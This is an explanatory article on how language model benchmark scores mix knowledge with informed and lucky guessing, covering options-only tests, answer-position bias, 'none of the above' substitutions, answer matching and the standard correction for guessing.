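# Separating informed guessing from knowledge in language model benchmark scores

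## What separates a guess from knowledge in a test score?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which word is likely to come next. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to test its abilities. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions the model answered correctly. Wrong answers and questions the model declined to answer both count as zero.

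A model's right answer raises its accuracy by the same amount whether the answer came from firm knowledge, from ruling out some possibilities and picking among the rest, or from luck. Psychometricians, who study how tests measure people, encountered this problem in students long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

A multiple-choice question offers one right answer among several wrong ones, called distractors. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) give a school-science example that asks what heat, light and sound are all forms of, with the options fuel, energy, matter and electricity. Without the options, it becomes a short-answer question, and the model has to produce "energy" by itself. Multiple choice dates from a Kansas reading test of 1914 and spread because it is easy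 to mark. It is still widely used in AI, and Balepur and colleagues count 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 as multiple choice. Short answers are harder to mark because "NYC" and "New York City" both have to count. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) proposes having a second language model compare each reply with a reference answer.

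The chance level is the accuracy a test-taker can expect from picking at random. With k options it is 1/k, or 25% for four options and 10% for ten. Short-answer questions have no fixed chance level, but a test-taker can still guess correctly when few answers are plausible.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

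To use these probabilities, testers can list the options with letters and compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D", or leave the list out and compare the probabilities of the full answer texts. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) explains that the second method can favour short options, because every extra token lowers the answer's total probability. Testers therefore often average over the tokens. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), which tested models on patient records, rescaled these averages to sum to one, took the highest as the model's answer, and recorded its value as the model's confidence. Outsiders cannot see the probabilities of closed models, so testers have to read the answer from the text the model writes, as they did for *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026).

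A model that writes text also needs a rule for turning probabilities into words. It can take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding), which gives the same output for the same input. Or it can draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so two runs may give different answers.

A model gives an answer whether it knows or is guessing. Suppose it assigns 0.97 to one option of a four-option question and 0.01 to each of the others, and on the next question assigns 0.28, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23. Under greedy decoding it picks the top option both times, and if both are right, it gets the same credit for each. The second pick is very close to a blind guess. The model would make the same pick every time, but it is a matter of luck whether such a slight preference matches the answer key.

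### From blind guess to misconception

Kroc (2023), in *Generalized measurement error*, describes three calculus students who choose the same correct option out of five and so get the same mark on an ordinary test. One has mastered the method. Another is unsure whether a certain rule applies, narrows the answer to two options, and picks one arbitrarily. The third has not studied and picks at random.

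The student who picked at random made a blind guess, an answer chosen with no information about which option is right. The one who had it down to two options had partial knowledge, which is information that rules out some answers or lowers their odds without settling the question. A choice based on partial knowledge is an informed guess, which is right more often than chance but not reliably. *A Family of Sequential Item Response Models for Multiple-Choice, Multiple-Attempt Test Items* (Lu, Fowler and Cheng, 2025) gives an expected mark of 1/K for complete ignorance on a question with K options, and 0.5 for a choice between two remaining options.

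Partial knowledge need not come in such neat steps. *Accounting for Persistence in Tests with Linear Ballistic Accumulator Models* (Ranger, Much and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a continuum. In one of the paper's models, a test-taker who gives up partway through a problem guesses, and the probability of guessing right rises in a straight line from chance level at no progress to 1 at the full solution. Someone who stops halfway through a four-option question would then have a 0.625 probability of guessing right. The straight line is a simplifying assumption, but a continuum seems closer to the truth than a strict division between knowing and not knowing.

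Misconceptions fall outside this range. A misconception is a wrong answer held with confidence. *Linking neuroscientific research on decision making to the educational context* gives the example of the common belief that heavier balls fall faster even without air resistance. Someone with that belief who sees "the heavier ball lands first" among four options will choose it every time and score zero, while a blind guesser averages 0.25. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (Frary, 1980) compared six ways of answering and scoring multiple-choice tests and showed that misinformation always gives a lower expected score than complete ignorance.

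A wrong answer can come from a failed guess or a misconception, but only failed guesses suggest that the score also includes lucky ones. If a model guesses blindly on 40 four-option questions, it should get about 30 wrong and 10 right, so 30 wrong guesses suggest about 10 undeserved points, while 30 misconceptions suggest none. The standard correction for guessing treats every wrong answer as a failed guess, although a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model guessed or had a misconception.

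Research on language models has often failed to make a related distinction, between confident errors and replies in which the model expresses doubt. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that "hallucination" should mean only the first. Of the hallucination papers they audited, 35% defined it that way.

### Where guessing stops and knowing starts

A model's support for an answer can fall anywhere between 0.28 and 0.97, so someone has to decide how much support counts as knowing. The simplest criterion is a probability threshold. It corresponds to what philosophers call the Lockean thesis, the view that believing something means giving it a high enough probability. A threshold is easy to apply, but the cut-off is a choice, and a high probability can be fragile.

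Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested how stable language models' beliefs are in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They start from the Humean thesis, which holds that a belief must be probable and must stay probable when one assumes other things that one does not reject. A model might support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France" but not rule out "Oslo is in Sweden", which makes the Oslo belief less stable. Across 12 models, they used classifiers trained on the models' internal activity to estimate how probable each believed statement remained when paired with other statements the model did not disbelieve. A statement's stability is the share of pairings in which its probability stayed above the threshold for belief. In the typical model, a statement's own probability explained less than half of the variation in stability. Among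 beliefs of equal probability, the less stable ones moved more when a user challenged them, in 83% of the combinations of model and subject. The threshold was low, though, because the classifier chose between true, false and neither, so a statement could in principle count as believed with a probability only slightly above a third.

A more practical test of stability is whether the right answer survives repetition or rewording, and the result depends heavily on how strict the rule is. *HACK* (2025) reserves its top category for questions a model gets right in six attempts out of six. Kim and colleagues test whether the knowledge is accessible at all, so they accept one right answer under any equivalent wording or setting. On a four-option question, a model that guesses at random each time would pass the six-out-of-six rule about once in 4,000 tries, but given ten wordings, it would get at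 least one right 94% of the time. The lenient rule is therefore much safer on short-answer questions, where a random guess is rarely right.

Both of those rules use only the answers a model gives. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) instead pairs each correct answer with each plausible incorrect one, and defines knowledge of a fact as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. Knowledge of a fact therefore ranges from 0 to 1, and one right answer does not establish that it is 1. The result also depends on how the answers are scored. A classifier applied to the models' internal states showed on average 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the models' output probabilities did. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts, so by this definition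 a model can know a fact and still answer wrongly.

Testers can also ask a model to justify its answers. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models had to judge whether proofs were correct. OpenAI's o3 scored 92% when it only had to give a verdict and 82% when it also had to explain it. Some of that gap may reflect trouble with explaining rather than guessing, but a correct explanation is much harder to guess than a yes-or-no verdict, which is right half the time by chance.

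*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) isolates luck more cleanly by giving models questions they could not settle without looking up a missing piece of evidence. Each prompt was consistent with two hidden versions of the facts, one that made a given answer right and one that made it wrong. In 21 of 64 cases, the model answered without the evidence. Eleven of those answers were right and ten were wrong, about what chance would give, but a count of right answers would have credited all eleven.

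### Why a lucky right answer is not knowledge

Most philosophers would not call those eleven answers knowledge, though they disagree about why. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) sets out five accounts of knowledge and translates each into a test for language models.

Crispin Sartwell argues that knowledge is simply true belief. On his account, a lucky guess is not knowledge because a guess is not a belief, which has to fit with everything else the person believes. The more familiar account also requires justification, so a guess fails because nothing supports it. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that justification may not be enough. In a well-known case of this type, a man sees a dog in a field and mistakes it for a sheep, while a real sheep stands out of sight behind it. His belief that the field contains a sheep is true and he has a reason for it, but he is right by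 accident.

Virtue accounts of knowledge, such as Linda Zagzebski's, require believers to reach the truth because they sought it in a sound way. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies Ernest Sosa's similar distinction between success through competence and success through luck to models that take the correct action and then explain it wrongly. J. L. Austin's account, as Fierro and colleagues read it, is more pragmatic and depends on whether a belief leads to further correct and relevant predictions. Timothy Williamson declines to break knowledge into parts, so his account gives a tester few criteria to apply.

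Whether a model knows a fact can depend on which account of knowledge is applied. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals. It answered yes and gave sound reasons, so it passes the justification test. But it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, so it fails Sartwell's demand for coherence. Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. The virtue account was the most popular among the philosophers, with 62% agreeing, and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with it. It is also among the hardest to test, because it requires evidence about how the model reached its answer, which a benchmark score does not provide.

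### Three models with the same score

Three imaginary models each have an expected score of 70 on a test of 100 four-option questions. Model A knows 60 answers and guesses blindly on the other 40 (60 + 40 × 0.25 = 70). Model B knows 40 answers and guesses between two remaining options on the other 60 (40 + 60 × 0.5 = 70). Model C has a 0.7 chance of answering each question correctly (100 × 0.7 = 70). The number of answers each model "knows" depends on how high its chance of answering correctly must be to count as knowledge.

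| Model | Expected right answers | Known, if knowing takes a probability above 0.6 | Known, if it takes a probability above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 100 | 0 |

Accuracy does not distinguish these models, and more tests of the same kind would not help. If the testers drew 100 new questions each time from a large pool with the same mix, each model would have a 0.7 chance of getting each question right, and the three models' scores would have the same distribution. Repeating the same 100 questions is more informative, provided the models guess afresh each time, because the standard deviation of the scores would be about 2.7 points for A, 3.9 for B and 4.6 for C.

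Real scores can be interpreted in the same range of ways. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) analyses the results of Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult four-option science questions. The model was right in 38.6% of the replies that matched one of the options. If, like model A, it either knows an answer or guesses blindly, it knew about 18% of the answers, and 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. But a model that knew none of the answers, and could narrow 54% of the questions to two options, would also score 38.6%. Althoubi acknowledges that partial knowledge would make the share of known answers lower than his estimate.

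A tester needs more than the chosen option to separate the three models. The model's confidence could help if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A calibrated model A would report 100% on 60 questions and 25% on 40, model B 100% on 40 and 50% on 60, and model C 70% on every question. All three average 70%, so the spread of their confidence distinguishes them. The ordinary wording of replies is a poor substitute. In the tests reported in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), three quarters of wrong answers had no hedge such as "probably", and 40% of answers without a hedge were wrong.

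Another candidate is abstention, which means declining to answer because of uncertainty, for example by saying "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions a model answers. Suppose each of the three models abstains whenever its chance of being right is below 0.6. Model A then answers 60 questions and model B answers 40, all correctly, while model C answers all 100 and gets 30 wrong. Their accuracies become 60%, 40% and 70%, so model C has the highest accuracy even though it is the only one that makes mistakes. This is a good reason to report coverage beside accuracy, as Althoubi recommends.

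Abstention also loses information. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the “Don’t Know” Response Option*, which covers tests of autism knowledge, lists the masking of partial knowledge among the concerns about such an option. Model B would answer "I don't know" to 60 questions, and its results would not show that it had correctly eliminated two options in each.

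## How much of a multiple-choice score can come from the options alone?

The 25% chance level for a four-option question is valid only if the options contain no hint about which one is right. Testers can check this by showing a model the options without the question. If there is no hint, the model should score about 25%. On widely used benchmarks, models usually score well above that.

### Scores without the question

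Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran one of the first tests of this kind on language models. They gave Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2 only the options from three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) and HellaSwag (common sense). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always picking the letter that is most often right. Llama 2 reached 58.5% on HellaSwag.

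Memorisation could explain such scores if the models had seen the tests in training. To test this, the researchers showed each question with the right answer in all four positions, so that only a model that had memorised the letter could do well. None did, although this would not detect a model that had memorised the wording of the answers. The researchers also had the models judge each option separately. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, which suggests that they were comparing the options. For example, an even number stands out among three odd ones.

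A model trained to pick the right answer from the options alone can do much better. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to do this and then tested it on questions held out from that training.

| Benchmark | Chance level | Accuracy from options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
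| GoldenSwag (a cleaned-up HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, including extra distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo. The extra options lowered the chance level from 25% to 10%, but accuracy from the options alone rose slightly. These figures measure how well a program can separate right options from wrong ones after special training, which is better than an ordinary model does. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

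Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They drew 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. Each model answered with the full question and with the options alone, both with and without writing out its reasoning first. With the options alone, all 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC.

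Reasoning helped less when the question was missing. It significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the question, and in 15 when they did not. GPT-5 Mini's score from the options alone rose only slightly when its reasoning effort was increased from low to high. The most worrying results came from SuperGPQA, where GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R, answering without reasoning, scored little better with the question than without it. Most of their ordinary score could therefore have come from the options. Reasoning noticeably widened the gap between their scores with and without the question.

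### Shallow cues and legitimate inference

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger studied how models answer without seeing the question by reading 180 of the reasoning texts that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B wrote on ARC. Some relied on shallow cues, such as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, rejected options that were false whatever the question was, noticed what several options had in common, or worked out what the question probably was. When a model inferred a question, it matched the real one 83% of the time if the model then answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly.

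Balepur, Desai and Rudinger therefore argue that success without the question is not always a flaw in the benchmark. A model that reconstructs the missing question and answers it is using the knowledge the question was meant to test, much as a student with partial knowledge does. This argument depends on the model's written reasoning fairly describing how it chose. The reasoning passed several checks (GPT-5 could predict the chosen answer from it more than 90% of the time), but the researchers treat it only as soft evidence. They also cannot rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training.

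*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that uses language models to find bad multiple-choice questions. The toolkit flags a shortcut only when models pick the right option without seeing the question and also fail to infer what the question was. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, adding the second requirement cut the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%.

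This is a good defence of the benchmarks but a weaker one of the scores. A model that reconstructs a question from its four options is still making an informed guess, however skilful the inference, because it had help from the options. Users rarely supply four possible answers when they ask their own questions.

Some questions are flawed by any standard. One ARC question is about what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine because everything else belongs in a kitchen. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger repaired the question by replacing the car engine with a gas stove, following the exam-writing rule that options should be of the same kind. Gemini then picked the glass bottle, which is wrong. The repair removed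 the undeserved point, but Gemini still picked an odd one out.

### Why filtering is not enough

One remedy is to delete every question that a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this with 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine publishes for testing candidate judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options of each question, eight times in random orders, and was right 38.3% of the time. It got 1,419 questions right all eight times, compared with an average of 0.2 for random guessing. Ovcharov removed the questions that Haiku got right at least five times, which left 8,128.

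Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining options and, judged by that score, they did not give away the answers. But GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the same options in August 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3% in November. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.0%, and most of the weaker models stayed near chance.

A question about what children under 14 may do independently shows how a model can use the options alone. The right option, "perform minor everyday transactions", is a phrase from Ukraine's civil code, while the distractor "perform various everyday transactions" is not legal language. A model that knows the code can therefore tell them apart without the question. Stronger models probably do better from the options alone because they know more law. Ovcharov also checked whether these models remembered the published questions, by hiding a distractor and asking for its exact wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro could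 reproduce some of the distractors, but it did no better from the options alone on those questions than on the others.

Rewriting the distractors did not work either. When Ovcharov replaced them with correct answers to other questions, Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. That is below chance, so a test-taker could still exploit the options by avoiding whichever one looks best. The format used in LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, did work. Its options are combinations such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on these without the question.

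None of these tests measures how much the options contribute when the model also sees the question. GPT-5.6 got 95.8% on a sample of the filtered Ukrainian set when it could see the questions, so it presumably knew most of the answers that it could also have picked from the options alone. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built a set of 820 commonsense questions to catch models that rely too heavily on the options. They found no such reliance in 12 models, now more than two years old, that saw both question and options, and they argue that shortcuts alone do not explain high leaderboard rankings.

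The options matter most on questions the model can't otherwise answer. Model A in the previous section scored 70 out of 100 by knowing 60 answers and guessing the rest blindly. If the options let a model guess right 40% of the time, the same score means it knows only 50 (50 + 50 × 0.4 = 70). At 51.5%, GPT-5.6's rate on the Ukrainian questions, it knows about 38. These figures assume that the options reveal as much on questions the model doesn't know as on the others, which may well overstate how often it guesses right. Still, the estimate of what the model knows depends heavily on this rate, which testers seldom measure.

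### Favourite letters and positions

A model can also beat chance without reading the options if it favors a position where the right answer appears more often than chance. On the filtered Ukrainian questions, Llama 3.1 8B's score of 29.2% with the question hidden is weak evidence of legal knowledge, because it answered A 92% of the time and A was right 29% of the time. Ovcharov estimates the score that such a habit would produce by multiplying the share of a model's answers at each position by the share of right answers there, and adding up the products. Llama's estimate is 28.7%, only half a point below its actual score. GPT-5.6 scored 26.5 points above its estimate.

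Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, compared a model's preference for certain answer letters to the exam strategy of choosing A when in doubt. They made four versions of MMLU, each with a different letter that was never the right answer, and took a model's lowest score across the four. Someone who always answers A gets about 25% on a balanced test but zero on this measure, because A is never right in one of the versions. GPT-2 fell from 23.1% to 0.7% and a small Mistral model from 39.3% to 27.3%, while Llama 3 fell only slightly, from 57.4% to 56.0%.

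Whether a preference for certain answer positions earns points depends on where the right answers are. Language models now write many tests, and *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that these models place right answers unevenly. Llama models favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended towards B, and nearly all models used D too rarely. A model taking a test could score higher if it prefers the same positions as the model that wrote the questions.

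Letter preferences seem to matter mainly when a model is nearly undecided between options. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 12 benchmarks. The study asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once in each position. A question counted as a flip if the model chose different options in different rotations. Less accurate models flipped far more often (the rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.95). For a given model, the flips were concentrated on questions where its top two options had similar probabilities, as one would expect if option order decided the answer when the model was close to guessing.

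The overall share of answers under each letter mixes two things: how often the model flips, and which letters it favours when it does. A question that does not flip puts one answer under each letter over a full set of rotations, because the chosen option moves through all the positions. So with K options and a flip rate F, the share of all answers under a given letter is

(1 − F) × 1/K + F × g,

where g is that letter's share of the answers to flipping questions. Suppose a model flips on 40% of four-option questions and puts half of those answers under A. Its overall share for A is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 35%. Another model flips on only 20%, puts three quarters of those answers under A, and also ends up at 35%. The first model is unsure about twice as many questions, but a count of letters makes the two look the same.

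Ok and colleagues found that the usual remedies also address different parts of the problem. Dividing out a model's estimated preference for each letter spread its answers more evenly across the letters but left almost all the flips. Combining the probabilities from one order and its reverse removed about a third of the flips, partly because the model settled on the same wrong option each time. Because a stable answer can still be wrong, they recommend reporting accuracy alongside both measures.

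Position bias is generally weaker in newer models. On video questions, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that it narrows in frontier models but does not disappear. Sonnet 4.6 still has a strong bias when it lacks information. When Ovcharov hid the Ukrainian questions, the model picked the last option 45% of the time, and its accuracy ranged from 12.2% with the right answer first to 65.0% with it last. It avoided the first option almost as much when he labelled the options with numbers or Cyrillic letters, so it was avoiding the position rather than the letter.

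### Elimination and the least wrong option

A model that favors no answer position and gets no hint from the wording may still get a question right without knowing the answer. It can eliminate some options, as model B did in the previous section, or rank all four and pick the best, even if it would accept several of them as true.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for that last pattern in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*. They kept only the MMLU and medical questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options, which ought to be the questions it knows best. Then they asked the model about each option separately, as a question about whether that option was correct. On the MMLU questions, GPT-4o accepted 95.1% of the right options but rejected only 73.0% of the wrong ones. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 97.2% and 41.7%.

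A model can choose the right answer every time and still accept a distractor when it sees one alone. In some cases the model may just tend to say yes, which would raise the first figure and lower the second. But the results fit the idea that models pick the least wrong option. They also show that consistent answers are limited evidence of knowledge, since these models had already passed a strict consistency test.

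### When the right option disappears

Removing the right option should show whether models rely on comparing the options. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the right option in each question with "None of the other answers", which then became the right answer. To choose it, a model has to reject all the other options. They used 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from a private set of Spanish university entrance exams.

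| Model | MMLU accuracy, original | MMLU accuracy, right option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |

On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exams. The models' ranking also changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from second place to fifth on the English MMLU, and DeepSeek-R1-70B overtook it along with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models that fell furthest had been relying on memory rather than reasoning. The smaller loss on the private exams, which no model could have seen in training, gives this conclusion some support.

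But being unable to guess from the options or recall a memorized answer cannot explain the whole drop. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9% where blind guessing would give about 25%, so it must have been avoiding the new option. *None of the Others* suggests that models probably learned in training that this phrase is rarely the right answer. A model with that habit will lose points even on questions it understands.

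Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on this point in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*. They tested 28 models on suitable MMLU questions. Accuracy changed little when "None of the above" replaced a distractor, but fell by 30–50% when it replaced the right answer. DeepSeek-V3, for example, went from 90.8% to 65.7%. The drop was smallest in mathematics, where a model can calculate the answer and find that it isn't among the options. Students also find such questions harder. In an earlier experiment they cite, students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418.

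Tam and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on questions with a "None of the above" option. Its accuracy when that option was right rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on ordinary questions hardly changed (63.2% to 63.6%). The training probably didn't teach it that many new facts, so unfamiliarity with the format must have caused much of the original drop. But part of the recovery came from simply choosing "None of the above" more often, since accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when that option was wrong.

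Replacing an option with "None of the above" can also spoil a question. One MMLU item is about the name for an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind, and the right answer is "a fetus". If "None of the above" replaces that answer, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice. In *WiCkeD*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) tried to avoid this problem by training a classifier to find questions with a best answer rather than a single correct one. They left those questions, about 20% of MMLU, unchanged.

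In the remaining questions, WiCkeD replaces a randomly chosen option with "None of the above", so with four options the right one is removed only about a quarter of the time. Even so, the average accuracy of 18 open-weight models across six benchmarks fell by about 12 points. Qwen2.5-7B fell furthest, from 74.7% to 54.9%. It had been about two points behind Llama 3.1 70B, a model ten times its size, and ended up 12 points behind. When models reasoned before answering, accuracy still fell by an average of 5.2 points, compared with 5.6 without reasoning, on the three benchmarks where Elhady and colleagues tested this.

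Such drops suggest that the original score depended on the format, but they don't show how many guesses it included. The same change removes a familiar answer that the model could recognise, makes it reject every other option, and requires it to choose a phrase that it may have learned to avoid. The drop in accuracy alone doesn't show how much each of these effects contributed.

### What happens without any options

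Testers can avoid most of these problems by removing the options and using answer matching, in which a second model marks each reply against a reference answer. *Answer Matching* tested the method on hard mathematics problems, where a rule-based program can check whether an answer is correct. It measured agreement with the program's verdicts using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. A very small Qwen3 model reached 0.97 as a matcher, while multiple-choice marking of the same problems reached only 0.26. Of the errors in the multiple-choice marking, 85% were false positives, in which the tested model picked the right option but could not produce a right answer without the options.

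Another method had the model judge each option separately and gave credit only if it accepted the right one and rejected all the others. Overall accuracy was almost the same as with answer matching, about 50% against 52%. But agreement with the correct marking was only 0.43, because the method gave credit for different questions. A method can therefore get the total about right while poorly identifying which answers the model knows.

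Removing the options from GPQA-Diamond lowered accuracy by more than 20% across models, and the best model tested scored 60% without them. Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM 2 dropped sharply in the GPQA-Diamond rankings, and Gemma 3 27B fell in the MMLU-Pro rankings, while several GPT models rose. The gap remains in newer systems. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro scored 11 points higher on multiple-choice questions about the news than on free-answer ones, and GPT-4o mini scored 21 points higher.

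Lost guesses probably account for more of this drop than of the "none of the above" drops, since there is no strange new option to avoid. But recalling an answer is harder than recognising it, and a model that can't produce a name but readily picks it from a list has at least partial knowledge, and arguably more. The options can also show what kind of answer the question's author wanted. Without them, more than half of the questions were too vague or had several right answers, and the *Answer Matching* team had to discard them. The remaining questions were disproportionately from science and mathematics, so the results may not hold for the full benchmarks. The team did not test whether a model could get wrong answers accepted by being vague or giving several answers at once.

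### Flawed questions in widely used benchmarks

Badly written questions can also make a score too low. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues ran BenchMarker on up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. It checks for shortcuts, for questions that are already online and so may have been in a model's training data, and for violations of 19 rules that educators use when writing exams. The results are estimates because language models judge the questions. GPT-5 agreed with human labels on shortcuts 82% of the time.

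BenchMarker found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions online. Every HellaSwag question broke at least two question-writing rules, and educators consider a question with that many violations unacceptable in an exam. Questions from real student exams had far fewer writing errors than those written by crowdworkers or programs, but they appeared online more often, for example on flashcard sites.

The researchers then compared the accuracy of 10 models on flawed and sound questions. Averaged over the benchmarks, accuracy was 75% on questions with two or more writing errors and 84% on the rest. In some benchmarks, models were more accurate on questions that were found online. In MMLU, for example, they scored 85% on those questions and 75% on the rest. Shortcuts had mixed effects. The comparisons are between different questions, so some of the gaps may reflect subject or difficulty.

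Removing the questions with shortcuts did not change the ranking of the 10 models, and neither did removing those found online. Removing the questions with two or more writing errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first, ahead of GPT-5, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random caused smaller changes.

Attempts to fix a benchmark can introduce new errors. GoldenSwag has fewer questions with several right answers than HellaSwag (4% instead of 18%), but more in which the grammar of the question and the options doesn't match (79% instead of 68%). The distractors added in MMLU-Pro made the test harder, partly because some of them are correct. BenchMarker estimates that the share of questions with a correct distractor rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. One such question is about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits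 certain particles. The answer key has "zero", but one of the distractors is "does not change", so a model that has worked out the answer still has to guess which of the two is scored as correct.

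## Can a formula subtract the guesses?

The standard correction for guessing, which psychometricians also call formula scoring, uses a model's wrong answers to estimate how many of its right answers were lucky, then subtracts that estimate from its score. It needs only the numbers of right and wrong answers.

### Deriving the correction

The correction assumes that test-takers either know an answer or pick at random among all k options. Suppose someone guesses on G questions. On average, G/k of the guesses are right and G × (k − 1)/k are wrong. If all the known answers are right, the W wrong answers are all failed guesses. So G = W × k/(k − 1), and the number of lucky guesses is G/k = W/(k − 1). Subtracting these from the R right answers gives

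corrected score = R − W/(k − 1).

Skipped questions count as neither right nor wrong. Frary's *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (1988) gives the example of a student who gets 25 right and 12 wrong on a five-option test and skips the other 13 questions. Twelve wrong answers suggest three lucky guesses, so the formula subtracts three from 25, giving a corrected score of 22.

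The three models from the first section are each expected to get 70 questions right and 30 wrong, so the formula corrects each score to 70 − 30/3 = 60. The table adds a fourth model with some misconceptions.

| Model | Behaviour on 100 four-option questions | Expected right answers | Answers known | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Knows 60, guesses blindly on 40 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| B | Knows 40, guesses between two options on 60 | 70 | 40 | 60 |
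| C | Has a 0.7 chance on every question | 70 | Depends on the threshold | 60 |
| D | Knows 50, has misconceptions about 10, guesses blindly on 40 | 60 | 50 | 46.7 |

The correction is right for model A. It gives model B 20 points too many, because B gets only one wrong answer for each lucky one, not the three that the correction assumes. Model C's corrected score of 60 has no clear meaning, because the number of answers C knows depends on the threshold.

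The error for model D goes the other way. Only 30 of its 40 wrong answers were failed guesses, but the formula counts all 40 as failed guesses and subtracts 13.3 points instead of 10. Each misconception therefore lowers D's corrected score by an extra third of a point. On a four-option test, a model gains the same amount on average from each question it has narrowed to two options. If a model had ten misconceptions and ten questions narrowed to two options, the errors would cancel on average and its corrected score would be accurate by accident.

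Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that people either know the answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". Frary considers the name "correction for guessing" a serious misnomer, because the corrected score does not estimate what someone would have scored without guessing.

### Rescaling scores against chance

Language models usually answer every question on a benchmark, so the number of wrong answers is just the total minus the right ones. For a model with accuracy a, the corrected score as a share of the questions is then

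(a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

With four options, the formula turns 25% into 0% and 70% into 60%, and leaves 100% unchanged. It applies the same linear rescaling to every model's score, so it can't change their ranking. The gaps between models grow by a third, but so does the random error in their scores.

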